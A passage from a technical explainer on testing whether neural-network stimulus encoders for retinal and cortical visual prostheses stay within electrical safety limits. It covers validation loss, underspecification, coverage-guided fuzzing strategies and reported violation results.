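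This example also assumes that the bad output makes the percept worse. But an impossible pulse can bring the predicted percept closer to the target, as in the round phosphene example. The violation would then slightly lower the average loss.

One unsafe output per 10,000 images could still matter in daily use. A device that updates the stimulus 20 times a second processes 10,000 images in a little over eight minutes, so it would produce about seven unsafe outputs an hour. Successive camera images are similar, so these outputs would probably come in runs. A run is more worrying than the same number of isolated unsafe outputs, because the evidence on tissue damage mostly concerns prolonged stimulation.

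The highest loss in the validation set would not reveal an unsafe stimulus whose predicted percept is accurate. The loss measures how poor the percept is, so it would be low for that stimulus. Reporting the highest loss alongside the average would still be useful, because it would expose the image with a loss of 5.

### Validation images resemble the training images

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains that a held-out test supports a claim about a network's overall performance on future data from the same source as the training data, but not about any single output or about data from a different source.

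The retinal encoder's data came from a collection of handwritten digits, each pale on a plain dark background. A camera on a pair of glasses would instead capture doorways, faces, windows with bright sunlight behind them and cluttered kitchen tables.

Using photographs narrows this difference, but the way researchers choose them can widen it again. In 2022, Granley and colleagues also trained an encoder on pictures of everyday objects. They first removed 15,566 images with more than 15 objects, 42,289 with no sufficiently large object of a suitable kind, and 434 in which the objects were too dim. They then separated the remaining objects from their backgrounds, using outlines supplied with the dataset, and divided the images into training and test sets. These choices make sense for a study of image quality with a low-resolution implant. But because the 11,883 test images came from the same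 filtered collection as the training images, the test could not show how the encoder responds to a cluttered or dim scene.

An implant could simplify each camera image before the encoder receives it, which would make everyday input look more like the training data. *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* takes this approach and trains its encoder on images chosen to resemble the simplified scenes. This should help when the simplification works, but when it produces a wrong result, the encoder may receive an image unlike any in its training or validation sets.

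The validation loss contains no information about unfamiliar images, which may or may not produce unsafe stimuli. The retinal encoder's design does not ensure safe outputs either, because its ReLU output layer sets no upper limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the outputs do have a maximum, but it could be far above the safety limits.

### Networks with equal scores can behave differently

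D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

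$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The two versions fit the early data equally well. According to the full model, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. A test on more data from the early weeks could not show which forecast was right.

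D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

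A second experiment used ten networks that diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, which also differed only in a random seed, here used in the final stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard one, and a smaller set produces more variation by chance. A statistical test that allowed for the difference in size still found more variation than chance would readily explain. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also addresses underspecification.

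These experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers, so they are only indirectly relevant to the safety of stimulus encoders. Two results from visual prostheses are more directly relevant. In the study by de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, the two training runs that lit the background instead of the letter differed from the other three only in their random starting weights. Lighting the background of a thin letter activates far more electrodes than lighting the letter, so the starting weights alone can greatly change the number of active electrodes.

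Two of Downing and colleagues' retinal encoders had almost the same validation loss, 0.0625 and 0.0628, but the second produced far fewer impossible pulses. The pair shows that encoders with nearly equal losses can produce very different numbers of impossible pulses. It is not a strict example of underspecification, because the second encoder also clips its frequencies, which means it moves any value outside a set range to the nearest edge of that range. To test for underspecification directly, researchers could retrain one encoder design from many random starting points and count the impossible pulses from each.

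Underspecification may also be useful, because if many encoders achieve the same loss, some may be much safer than others, and a developer might be able to choose a safer one without reducing predicted image quality. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar point about enforcing desirable behaviour in general. But a developer who compares encoders only by their validation loss cannot identify the safer ones.

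### The measurement gap and the sampling gap

A test can miss an unsafe output in two ways. In a measurement gap, a tested output has the unsafe property, but the score does not measure it. For example, the encoder might specify a 24-millisecond pulse at 50 hertz for a validation digit, and the validation loss would not measure what makes that pulse unsafe. In a sampling gap, the test measures the property, but no tested input triggers it. For example, only a tilted, low-contrast photograph might lead to that pulse, and the validation set might contain no such photograph.

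A developer could close the measurement gap by counting violations on the validation set. The limits are explicit formulas, and checking a retinal stimulus takes 452 comparisons, or about 4.5 million for 10,000 images. A computer can do this so quickly that there is little reason to leave the check out. The developer could also record the largest violation proportion for each limit, so that an average does not hide one severe case.

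Counting violations on test images does not rule them out on other kinds of images. In experiments by Downing and colleagues, none of 10,000 test images produced an impossible pulse from the retinal encoder, but altered images did. A developer who relied on the count would have concluded that the encoder had learned to avoid such pulses. At most, a count of zero puts an upper limit on how common violations are among images from the same source.

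A larger validation set of the same kind would lower that limit, but it still wouldn't test the encoder on other kinds of image. Adding more varied images is more useful, though someone has to choose the variations, and the dangerous ones may not be obvious.

The retinal encoder's input also varies by patient, because it includes 13 patient parameters as well as an image. Testing every combination of the parameters' lowest and highest values would require $2^{13}$, or 8,192, simulated patients. With 10,000 images per patient, that is about 82 million tests, and it would still omit all intermediate values. Downing and colleagues averaged their results over three simulated users, which is reasonable for comparing test methods but covers very little of this range.

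Because of underspecification, a count of unsafe outputs applies only to the network that produced them. If the developer retrains the encoder, even with the same data and design, the new version may respond differently to unusual images, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

### The loss is also an imperfect guide to image quality

The validation loss can be misleading even as a measure of image quality. In 2022, Granley and colleagues trained one encoder only to reduce the average pixel error and another on their full loss, which also compared image features and smoothness. The first encoder had a 9% lower pixel error, but its percepts were disconnected. Their recognisability was 77.6%, compared with 99.0% for the second encoder.

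The full loss was not always reliable either. For the simulated patient with large, slightly elongated phosphenes, the encoder trained on a surrogate had a loss of 1.69, compared with 8.15 for the conventional encoder, but its digits were less recognisable (19.9% against 34.8%).

These comparisons use a digit-recognition network in place of a person. In the study by Schoinas and colleagues, 17 sighted students made the choices that guide the fitting procedure. In each of three conditions, each student made 60 choices, picking the better of two simulated percepts for a target described in words, such as "number eight". In the earlier simulations, a program made these choices, usually picking the percept with the lower loss.

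The students agreed with the simulated chooser in only about half the trials, as they would have by guessing. Some of the disagreement may arise because the algorithm selects pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and some of these were probably close. But close pairs are unlikely to explain all of it. In the 2023 simulations by Granley and colleagues, only about 38% of the choices were nearly random at the standard noise level, so a person who followed the loss in the remaining trials should have agreed clearly more than half the time. Granley and colleagues had set that noise level on the basis that a difference in loss above 0.01 made the better percept obvious to human observers, but the students' choices cast doubt on this.

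The final error was also higher, at 0.27 with human choices and 0.07 in the simulations. The figures may not be on the same scale, because Schoinas and colleagues call theirs a mean squared error, while the earlier figure also includes a penalty for differences in image features. Removing that penalty could only lower the earlier figure, so the different definitions would not explain the gap.

Even so, the students preferred the personalised encoder. In the main condition, 16 of the 17 favoured it over both the conventional encoder and a learned encoder with guessed patient parameters. All 17 favoured it when the assumed stimulation thresholds were wrong by up to 300%, and 14 did when the simulated patients fell outside the training range. Lowering the loss from several units to a few tenths therefore appears to produce a visible improvement. The losses of the retinal encoders that Downing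 and colleagues compared differ much less, ranging from 0.0500 to 0.0703, and the study with students gives little reason to think that people would rank these encoders in order of loss.

The students saw percepts from the same forward model that the encoder had learned to invert, so the study could not reveal errors in that model. Evidence from a real cortex suggests such errors are hard to avoid. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, the *Neuron* study of the 27-year-old participant, found that the brain's response to a stimulus depended on the state of the cortex at that moment. The forward models used to train the retinal and cortical encoders do not include this state, so they cannot predict how the response to the same stimulus changes with it.

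## Searching for violations with coverage-guided fuzzing

A developer who checks every validation output against the safety limits will find the violations in that set, but not those that only an unusual image triggers. Downing and colleagues search for such images automatically with coverage-guided fuzzing, a method from software testing. A fuzzer runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and checks for failures such as crashes. Random changes alone seldom reach the less-used parts of a program, so coverage-guided fuzzers also record coverage, for instance which lines of code have run so far. If an altered input makes a new line run, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further.

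A neural network needs a different measure of coverage, because it performs much the same calculations for every input. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) uses a nearest-neighbour search, and treats an input as new if the network's internal values are far from those for every earlier input. Most later work tests image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts with images that a classifier labels correctly, changes the lighting or adds blur, and records a failure if the label becomes wrong. This test is fair only if the object is still recognisable. With a stimulus encoder, the tester doesn't need a correct answer for each altered image, because the four conditions on pulses, charge, current and electrodes define a violation.

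### The algorithm step by step

The search begins with a set of seed images. Downing and colleagues ran each search strategy from six different seed sets, three from the encoder's own training data and three from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The photographs are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they are unlike the images the encoder learned from. The program then repeats four steps until it has tested a preset number of images:

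1. It chooses one seed, with a preference for seeds it has chosen less often.
2. It makes ten altered copies. Each copy gets one random change, such as a shift, a rotation, a change of size or brightness, blur, noise, or new values for some pixels.
3. It runs the encoder on each copy and checks the stimulus against the safety conditions. If the stimulus breaks any of them, the program adds the image to a list of violations.
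4. It calculates whether the copy raises coverage. If so, the copy joins the seeds.

The last two steps are independent. If an image breaks a limit but does not raise coverage, the program adds it to the list and doesn't alter it again. A safe image that raises coverage becomes a seed. Safe seeds matter because some violations may take several changes to reach. For example, brightening a digit might raise the total current from 3 to 4.5 mA, and enlarging the brighter copy might then raise it above the retinal limit of 6 mA, although neither change alone would have done so.

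Downing and colleagues chose ten copies per seed to explore each seed reasonably well without letting copies of one image crowd the seed set early in the search.

The program needs only the encoder's inputs and outputs, so an outside tester could run it on a company's encoder without seeing the weights.

### How the program chooses a seed

Downing and colleagues describe the choice as weighted by how often a seed has led to new violations. Their formula, however, uses only $u$, the number of times the program has already chosen the seed:

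$$w=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{u}{\gamma}, & u>1-p_{\min}\gamma\\[4pt] p_{\min}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the seed's weight, $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with use, and $p_{\min}$ is a minimum that keeps every seed in play. The rule comes from DeepHunter, a fuzzer for neural networks. In *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes DeepHunter, the condition in the first line is different:

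$$u<(1-p_{\min})\,\gamma$$

Vekariya and colleagues give the same condition as the 2018 paper, and the version in the encoder study is almost certainly a misprint. With $\gamma=20$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, DeepHunter's rule gives a new seed a weight of 1, which falls to 0.5 after ten choices and to 0.1 after eighteen, where it stays. In the encoder study's version, the condition becomes $u>-1$, which always holds. The minimum therefore never applies, and a seed chosen 25 times has a meaningless weight of −0.25.

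The misprint reverses the inequality and drops a pair of brackets. It also appears in the December 2025 preprint by Downing and colleagues, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce it. The program may well have used the correct rule, since negative weights would probably have caused noticeable errors.

Even the correct rule can concentrate the search on a few starting images. *DeepHunter* (2019) reports that choosing diverse seeds did more to raise coverage and reveal defects than choosing recent ones. But Vekariya and colleagues point out that the rule uses a separate count of alterations for each image, even when several images come from the same original. Every altered copy that joins the seeds starts at zero, so the descendants of one productive image can take up much of the search.

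Vekariya and colleagues measured this effect in classifiers for digits, house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. With DeepHunter's rule, an average of 65% of the starting images led to at least one failure. With TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recent images, the figure was 7%. With their own rule, which limits how often the program can alter images derived from one original, it was 78%. A similarly unbalanced search on an encoder could leave some types of starting image almost unexplored.

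### Two measures of coverage

The two coverage measures that worked best in the encoder tests both divide a range of values into bins and count how many bins the seeds have filled, but they use different values.

Violation-Output K-Multisection Violation Proportion, or VO-KMVP, uses violation proportions (each quantity divided by its limit). It can more simply be called proportion coverage. For pulse timing, the proportion is the length of the whole pulse divided by the time between pulse starts, so a 24-millisecond pulse at 50 hertz has a proportion of 1.2. The program calculates one proportion for each whole-array limit and one for each electrode under each per-electrode limit. It divides the range of each proportion into $K$ equal bins. In slightly condensed notation, the coverage of a seed set $S$ is

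$$\mathrm{Cov}(S)=\frac{1}{K J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[\exists x\in S:\; b_k\le r_j(x)<b_{k+1}\big]$$

$$J=|V_A|+|V_E|\times|I|$$

Here $r_j(x)$ is the $j$-th proportion for image $x$, and $b_k$ is the lower edge of bin $k$. The square brackets equal 1 if some image in $S$ falls in the bin and 0 otherwise. $|V_A|$ is the number of whole-array limits, $|V_E|$ the number of per-electrode limits, and $|I|$ the number of electrodes. For the retinal encoder, $J$ is $2+2\times225=452$, the same as the number of checks per image.

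A much smaller device with two electrodes, one whole-array limit and one per-electrode limit has three proportions. If each proportion has four equal bins from 0 to 2, each bin is 0.5 wide and there are 12 bins in all.

| Proportion | Seed | Altered image | Does the altered image fill a new bin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole array | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes, 0.5 to 1 |
| Electrode 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Yes, 1 to 1.5 |
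| Electrode 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

The seed fills three of the 12 bins, so coverage starts at 25%. The altered image fills two more and raises coverage to 42%, so the program keeps the image as a seed. It also adds the image to the list of violations, because electrode 1 is 10% over its limit. A near-copy of this image with proportions of 0.92, 1.12 and 0.61 would also go on the list, but it would fill no new bin, so the search wouldn't continue from it.

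Downing and colleagues write that this measure steers the search towards the safety boundary. Filling any new bin raises coverage, even if the bin is far below the limit, so an image with a proportion of 0.2 at electrode 2 would join the seeds in this example. The search still tends to move upwards if the original seeds have filled the low bins, because the empty bins are then the high ones. However, the measure can't distinguish severity at the top of the range, because the program puts every value above the range in the last bin. With a range of 0 to 2, proportions of 1.8 and 50 fall in the same bin.

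Violation-Output K-Multisection Output Coverage, or VO-KMOC, uses the encoder's raw outputs and can be called output coverage. Before the search, the program runs the encoder on a set of images and records the lowest and highest value of each output. It divides each range into $K$ bins and calculates

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S)=\frac{1}{K\,|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[\exists x\in S:\; lo_{o,k}\le \mathrm{val}(x,o)<lo_{o,k+1}\big]$$

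where $O$ is the set of outputs, $\mathrm{val}(x,o)$ is the value of output $o$ for image $x$, and $lo_{o,k}$ is the lower edge of that output's bin $k$.

Output coverage treats each output separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose one seed gives an electrode 2-millisecond phases at 50 hertz, and another gives the same electrode 12-millisecond phases at 20 hertz. Both pulses fit, with timing proportions of 0.2 and 0.48. A third image then produces 12-millisecond phases at 50 hertz, which is impossible. The program lists the violation, but output coverage doesn't rise because the earlier seeds already filled the bins for both values. Proportion coverage does rise, because the timing proportion of 1.2 is new.

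Proportion coverage can also miss differences between pulses. For instance, 200 µA for 2 ms and 400 µA for 1 ms both deliver 400 nC, so they fall in the same charge bin.

The number of bins also affects the search. If there are very few, the program keeps altering the original seeds because almost nothing counts as new, while very many bins lead it to keep nearly every copy. Downing and colleagues chose $K$ based on the number and types of violations found in short trial runs.

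### Why a raw count misleads

Once a search has found one violation, it can produce thousands more by changing a few pixels at a time. These images might all make the encoder specify the same impossible pulse for the same electrode, so a developer would learn little from the high count about what else could go wrong. Downing and colleagues therefore use two measures of how varied the violations are.

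Geometric diversity measures how much the violating images differ from each other. VGG16, an existing image-recognition network, turns each image into a list of features. The program stacks these lists as the rows of a matrix $A$ and calculates

$$\mathrm{GD}=\det\!\left(AA^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, this determinant is $1-c^2$. It is 1 for unrelated images ($c=0$), about 0.02 for very similar ones ($c=0.99$) and 0 for identical ones ($c=1$).

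Two different images can still trigger the same fault, so violation-space diversity compares the stimuli. For each electrode, the program records how far the stimulus exceeds the timing condition, how far it exceeds the charge limit, and the amplitude. The first two values are zero if the electrode is within the limit. This gives 675 numbers per stimulus for the retinal encoder. The program then calculates the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each number across the violating stimuli and combines them:

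$$\text{violation-space diversity}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \sigma_j^{2}}$$

The formula in the article omits the square from the deviations inside each $\sigma_j$. Unsquared deviations always add up to zero, so this is probably another misprint.

Leaving amplitudes aside, suppose a search finds 1,000 stimuli that all exceed the charge limit by 20% at electrode 5 and nowhere else. Their violation-space diversity is zero. If half of them instead exceed it by 20% at electrode 90, the standard deviations for electrodes 5 and 90 both become 0.1, and the diversity rises to 0.14.

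Including the amplitudes lets the measure reflect the whole-array limits, which have no per-electrode value. But differences between harmless amplitudes also raise the score. Both diversity measures depend on the number of examples, so Downing and colleagues calculate each one on five random subsets of 200 violations and average the results.

### Fifteen strategies at equal running time

Downing and colleagues compared their six new coverage measures with five existing neuron-based ones and four basic strategies that use no coverage.

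| Strategy | What the program keeps or counts |
|---|---|
| B-N | Alters the original seeds and adds none |
| B-A | Adds every altered image to the seeds |
| B-FR | Tests completely random images, without seeds |
| B-Local | Makes small changes to the seed with the most violations |
| N-NC | Neurons that have exceeded a fixed threshold |
| N-KMNC | Bins within each neuron's usual range |
| N-NBC | Neurons that have gone above or below their usual range |
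| N-SNAC | Neurons that have gone above their usual range |
| N-TKNC | Neurons that have been among the most active in their layer |
| VO-KMVP | Bins of violation proportions |
| VO-KMOC | Bins of encoder outputs |
| VO-KMVP-V | Bins of violation proportions, but only at or above 1 |
| VO-VCC | Whether each limit has been broken at least once |
| I-KMIC | Bins of brightness for each pixel |
| I-Div-Approx | Bins of image features |

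Each strategy had the same running time. Some coverage measures take longer to calculate, so the strategies that used them tested fewer images. This comparison suits a developer with a fixed amount of computing time, but a low score can reflect slow calculation as well as poor guidance.

The researchers rescaled the violation counts and the diversity scores to between 0 and 1 and averaged the two. A strategy with a combined score near 1 therefore did about as well as the best of those compared, but it may still have missed many violations.

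Local search (B-Local) was an outlier, and Downing and colleagues left it out of this scale. It found many near-copies of a few failures, so its violation scores were well above the top of the scale (1.60 for the retinal encoder and 2.80 for the cortical encoder), while its diversity scores were below the bottom (−0.78 and −0.94).

These figures also show a weakness in the combined score. Because it weights count and diversity equally, a very high count can compensate for very low diversity. Local search scores 0.41 on the retina but 0.93 on the cortex, close to the best strategies. The count and diversity scores are more informative separately.

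Among the other strategies, proportion coverage and output coverage performed best for both families of encoder. Downing and colleagues then compared the leading strategies again with each safety limit lowered by 10%. The caption of their second results table names the retinal encoders, but the accompanying text makes clear that the table covers the cortical ones. The combined scores were as follows.

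| Encoder family | Strategy | Charge limit lowered | Total current limit lowered | Active-electrode limit lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | VO-KMVP | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Retinal | VO-KMOC | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Retinal | VO-KMVP-V | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Retinal | B-FR | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Retinal | N-NC | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Cortical | VO-KMOC | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Cortical | VO-KMVP | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
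| Cortical | B-A | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Cortical | N-NC | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The order was the same as with the original limits. One score exceeds 1 because the scale comes from the original tests, and some previously safe stimuli count as violations under a lower limit.

In the retinal tests, VO-KMVP-V scored much lower than VO-KMVP, which differs only in that it also counts safe bins. This suggests that keeping safe images helps the search find violations. A search that keeps only images that break a limit in a new way cannot build up to its first violation through safe ones.

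The coverage measure made much less difference for the cortical encoder. Keeping every altered image (B-A) came within 0.005 to 0.043 of proportion coverage. With only six seed sets per strategy, the smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The cortical encoder sets only 60 amplitudes, so accumulated random changes may be enough to explore its outputs. The retinal encoder has more than ten times as many outputs, and some of its violations require particular combinations of them.

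The comparison somewhat favours the new measures, because Downing and colleagues tuned the bins for their own measures in trial runs but took the settings for the neuron measures from earlier studies of other networks. Tuning those settings might have narrowed the gap, but closing it would take a large improvement. On the retina, the best neuron measure scored only about a third as high as proportion coverage and did worse than completely random images.

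### The case against neuron coverage

Neuron coverage began as an attempt to find an equivalent of lines of code. In its simplest form (N-NC), it is the share of a network's neurons that have exceeded a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\big[\exists x\in S:\;\mathrm{val}(x,n)\ge t\big]$$

If a neuron has stayed at zero in every test, its outgoing weights have never affected an output and could cause an error when it becomes active. Tests that activate each neuron can reveal such errors, but they can miss others because a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. For example, every neuron in an encoder might have been active for some safe image, while no test had activated the combination that gives an electrode both a high amplitude and a long pulse.

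Some of the simpler measures also reach full coverage after only a few test inputs, as Huang, Sun and colleagues note in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*. After that, no altered image can raise coverage, so the measure no longer guides the search.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which were regression models that output numbers, as a stimulus encoder does. Test sets with higher neuron coverage tended to reveal fewer defects, and their images tended to be less natural. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and listed the link between coverage inside a network and the purpose of a test among the field's open problems.

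Vekariya and colleagues found weaker evidence against neuron coverage. They ran searches guided by each of seven coverage measures for 15,000 rounds, regardless of running time, and found only modest differences in how much of a network's behaviour the searches explored. Retraining the classifiers on the failures also improved them by similar amounts, whichever measure had guided the search. Running times differed widely. The fastest measure, which tracks how far an image's internal representation is from the average for its class, took about two hours on average. Basic neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and the version with bins took more than two days.

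Neuron coverage may therefore have done poorly in the encoder tests partly because it is slow to calculate. Slowness is unlikely to be the only reason, since a classifier's wrong labels and an encoder's excess charge are different kinds of failure, and only the new measures use the safety limits directly. Vekariya and colleagues' fastest measure would also need to be changed to work on an encoder, because an encoder's outputs have no classes. A developer could instead measure how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images as a whole.

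Faster software could also change the comparison. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, run the entire search on many images in parallel. In the same time, their program processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a conventional fuzzer and found up to four times as many violations. The smaller gain in violations suggests that speed alone has diminishing returns, though the two maximums may come from different tests.

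Zhang and Sui still use neuron coverage, but their program also keeps any input that causes a violation, whether or not it raises coverage. With access to the network's weights, it can also choose its alterations by calculating the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to bring the network closer to a failure. A developer who has an encoder's weights could use the same technique to raise the charge at a chosen electrode, instead of relying on random changes.

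The method accepts any linear inequality on the outputs as a safety condition. The limit on total current has this form, and so does the cortical charge limit, because pulse duration is constant there. The retinal conditions on charge and timing involve products of two outputs, and the limit on active electrodes involves counting. Applying the method to a retinal encoder would require adding these checks, which is easy because a fuzzer only has to calculate whether each output passes.

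### What the search leaves out

Fuzzing can prove that a violation exists, because it produces an image that anyone can run through the encoder again, but even full coverage cannot prove that there are none. In the small example above, four images could fill all 12 bins if all three proportions were 0.25 in the first image, 0.75 in the second, 1.25 in the third and 1.75 in the fourth. Nearly every combination of proportions would still be untested.

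Low coverage is also hard to interpret. A safe encoder could never fill the bins above 1, so its coverage in the same example could not exceed 50%. An unsafe encoder might have the same score after a short, poor search. Ruling out violations requires a mathematical proof about a stated set of inputs.

The number of violations also doesn't indicate how often they would occur in use. The program deliberately returns to images that increased coverage, so if 5% of its tests produce violations, the rate for ordinary camera images could be far lower. Estimating that rate requires images sampled from the conditions in which someone would use the implant.

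Some altered images may be unlike anything a camera would record. Because altered copies become seeds, changes can build up until the picture is meaningless. DeepHunter includes checks to keep altered images meaningful, but the published steps of the encoder search include no separate check for this. Vekariya and colleagues allow large changes but choose ones that imitate real conditions for a car camera, such as fog, rain and motion blur. A similar list for a prosthesis might include window glare, blur from a turning head, dim rooms and a dirty lens.

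How realistic the test images need to be depends on the purpose of the test. A violation caused by random noise is weak evidence of how an encoder will behave in a patient's kitchen, but it shows that the encoder itself does not always keep stimuli within the limits. A damaged camera or a faulty cable could send the encoder meaningless images, and the limits would apply to those as well.

The search alters images but not the 13 patient parameters, which vary only between the three simulated users. It could therefore miss unsafe stimuli that occur during fitting, even for a patient whose final settings are safe. The fitting procedure of Granley and colleagues tries different parameter values while the patient compares percepts, so on a real implant the encoder would produce stimuli from values that may be far from the patient's own. A tester could cover this case by altering the patient parameters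 along with the image and checking the outputs in the same way.

The program tests each image separately, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over repeated stimulation. Downing and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied to sequences if the program could alter them in suitable ways, such as changing the order or speed of the images. The tester would also need limits that apply over time, such as a maximum charge per minute, to detect harmful sequences of individually permitted stimuli.

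## What tests of retinal and cortical encoders found

Downing and colleagues also used their search, guided by proportion coverage, to compare six trained retinal encoders and three trained cortical encoders under identical conditions. As before, they averaged over three simulated users and over seed sets from both the training data and ImageNet. Among the retinal encoders, the one with the lowest listed validation loss had by far the most violations. Among the cortical encoders, the one with the lowest loss broke the active-electrode limit most often.

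### The six retinal encoders

The original retinal encoder, R-DSE, is the 2023 network by Granley and colleagues. Its successor, R-DSE-L, had more training data and a change that Downing and colleagues describe as "pulse duration modulating amplitude". The other four are versions of R-DSE-L. One clips its frequencies, and three have an extra penalty in the training loss, a technique called regularization. The penalties are of the L2 type, which grows with the square of an output. With a penalty on pulse duration, training minimises something like

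$$d(t,\hat t)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225} p_i^{2}$$

where $d$ is the image error, $p_i$ is the phase length at electrode $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty on frequency uses $f_i$ in place of $p_i$.

Downing and colleagues credit these variants to Schoinas and colleagues, whose paper describes only one encoder, with no penalties or clipping. Neither article gives the value of $\lambda$ or the clipping range, so anyone rebuilding the variants would have to look for these settings in the public code.

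Downing and colleagues present the violation counts as bar charts. Their text gives a number only for the original encoder and otherwise describes which counts rose or fell. The table compares each variant with R-DSE-L, and a dash means they describe no change for that type.

| Encoder | Difference | Validation loss | Timing | Charge | Total current | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DSE | original | 0.0500* | over 500,000, including charge | counted with timing | – | far more |
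| R-DSE-L | more training data, duration affects amplitude | 0.0625 | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| R-DSE-L-PR | penalty on pulse duration | 0.0703 | – | fewer | more | fewer |
| R-DSE-L-FR | penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | – | – | – | fewer |
| R-DSE-L-PR+FR | both penalties | 0.0592 | fewer | more | – | fewer |
| R-DSE-L-FC | frequency clipping | 0.0628 | largest reduction | – | – | – |

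Downing and colleagues left the original encoder's count off the chart because it was so high. They call the violations "events" but do not define the term. If every electrode counts separately, one image can produce up to 450 timing and charge events, so 500,000 events could come from as few as 1,112 images. If each image counts at most once per type, 500,000 events would require at least 250,000 images. The figure therefore shows that the search found violations easily, but not what percentage of images were unsafe.

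R-DSE-L has no safety penalty either, yet its count was low enough to plot. Most of the improvement over the original must therefore have come from the extra training data, the change involving pulse duration, or both. Testing each change separately would show which mattered. A wider range of training images could plausibly help, because fewer of the altered images would be unfamiliar to the encoder.

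The search found no retinal stimulus with more than 100 active electrodes. Downing and colleagues don't explain this, and it is a little surprising because photographs, unlike handwritten digits, fill the frame. With at most 100 active electrodes, every stimulus above the 6 mA current limit averaged more than 60 µA per active electrode. Since 60 µA is well below what the three Argus II users needed to see a phosphene, an encoder can exceed the total current limit without an extreme output at any electrode.

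### Are the losses comparable?

Both the preprint and the journal article have an asterisk beside 0.0500, and neither explains it. It probably means that Downing and colleagues took the figure from the 2023 paper, which reports a test loss of 0.05, and did not measure it again.

If so, the original encoder's loss may not be comparable with those of the other five. The later encoders had more training data, and their validation images may also have been different. If the change involving pulse duration altered the forward model, the two versions would also predict different percepts for the same stimulus, and so give different losses.

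The difference between 0.0500 and 0.0625 is therefore weak evidence that the original encoder produces better images than R-DSE-L. The case against relying on validation loss doesn't depend on that ranking, because the original encoder had a low loss by its developers' standard and the search still found more than half a million violations.

The five later encoders share a design, so their losses are probably comparable with one another. However, the losses in the table may include the penalties. If they do, the image errors of the three penalised encoders are lower than those losses. The frequency penalty would then look even better, and the duration penalty might not have worsened image quality.

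### Ten thousand test images and no impossible pulses

Downing and colleagues also checked the stimuli for the 10,000 test images used to calculate the validation loss. None of these images made the retinal encoder specify an impossible pulse, although the fuzzing search found such pulses. This comparison is not in the December 2025 preprint. The journal article does not name which of the six retinal encoders they tested, but the original is the most likely, since the MNIST test set contains exactly 10,000 digits.

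The missed pulses are an example of the sampling gap, but the ordinary images produced other violations. Downing and colleagues calculated a violation-space diversity score for these violations, using a method that draws subsets of 200 violating stimuli. If they followed that method here, at least 200 stimuli from the test set broke the charge or total current limit. That is 2% of 10,000 images, or a smaller share if the total covers all three simulated users. These violations fall in the measurement gap, so checking each stimulus against the limits was enough to find them.

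The test set's violations were also less varied than those from every search strategy except local search. The test images were not unusually similar, though their geometric diversity was lower than that of four strategies, including output coverage. Proportion coverage, the most successful retinal strategy, was not among those four, so it seems to have found more varied violations with less varied images. In the cortical tests, the ordinary images were varied too, but their violations were less diverse than those from the two best strategies. A developer who adds many different-looking images to a test set may still miss whole types of failure.

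Downing and colleagues attribute the impossible pulses to out-of-distribution inputs. They do not report separate results for searches that began with digits and searches that began with photographs, or how many alterations it took to produce the first impossible pulse. These details would help in judging the risk, because an impossible pulse from a digit shifted by a few pixels would be much more worrying than one from a photograph after 20 rounds of distortion.

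### How the penalties changed the violations

Granley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that penalties on the stimulus made it easy to constrain settings such as pulse duration. The later tests suggest this is true of individual settings. But the safety limits apply to products and sums of settings, and reducing one setting can lead the encoder to increase another.

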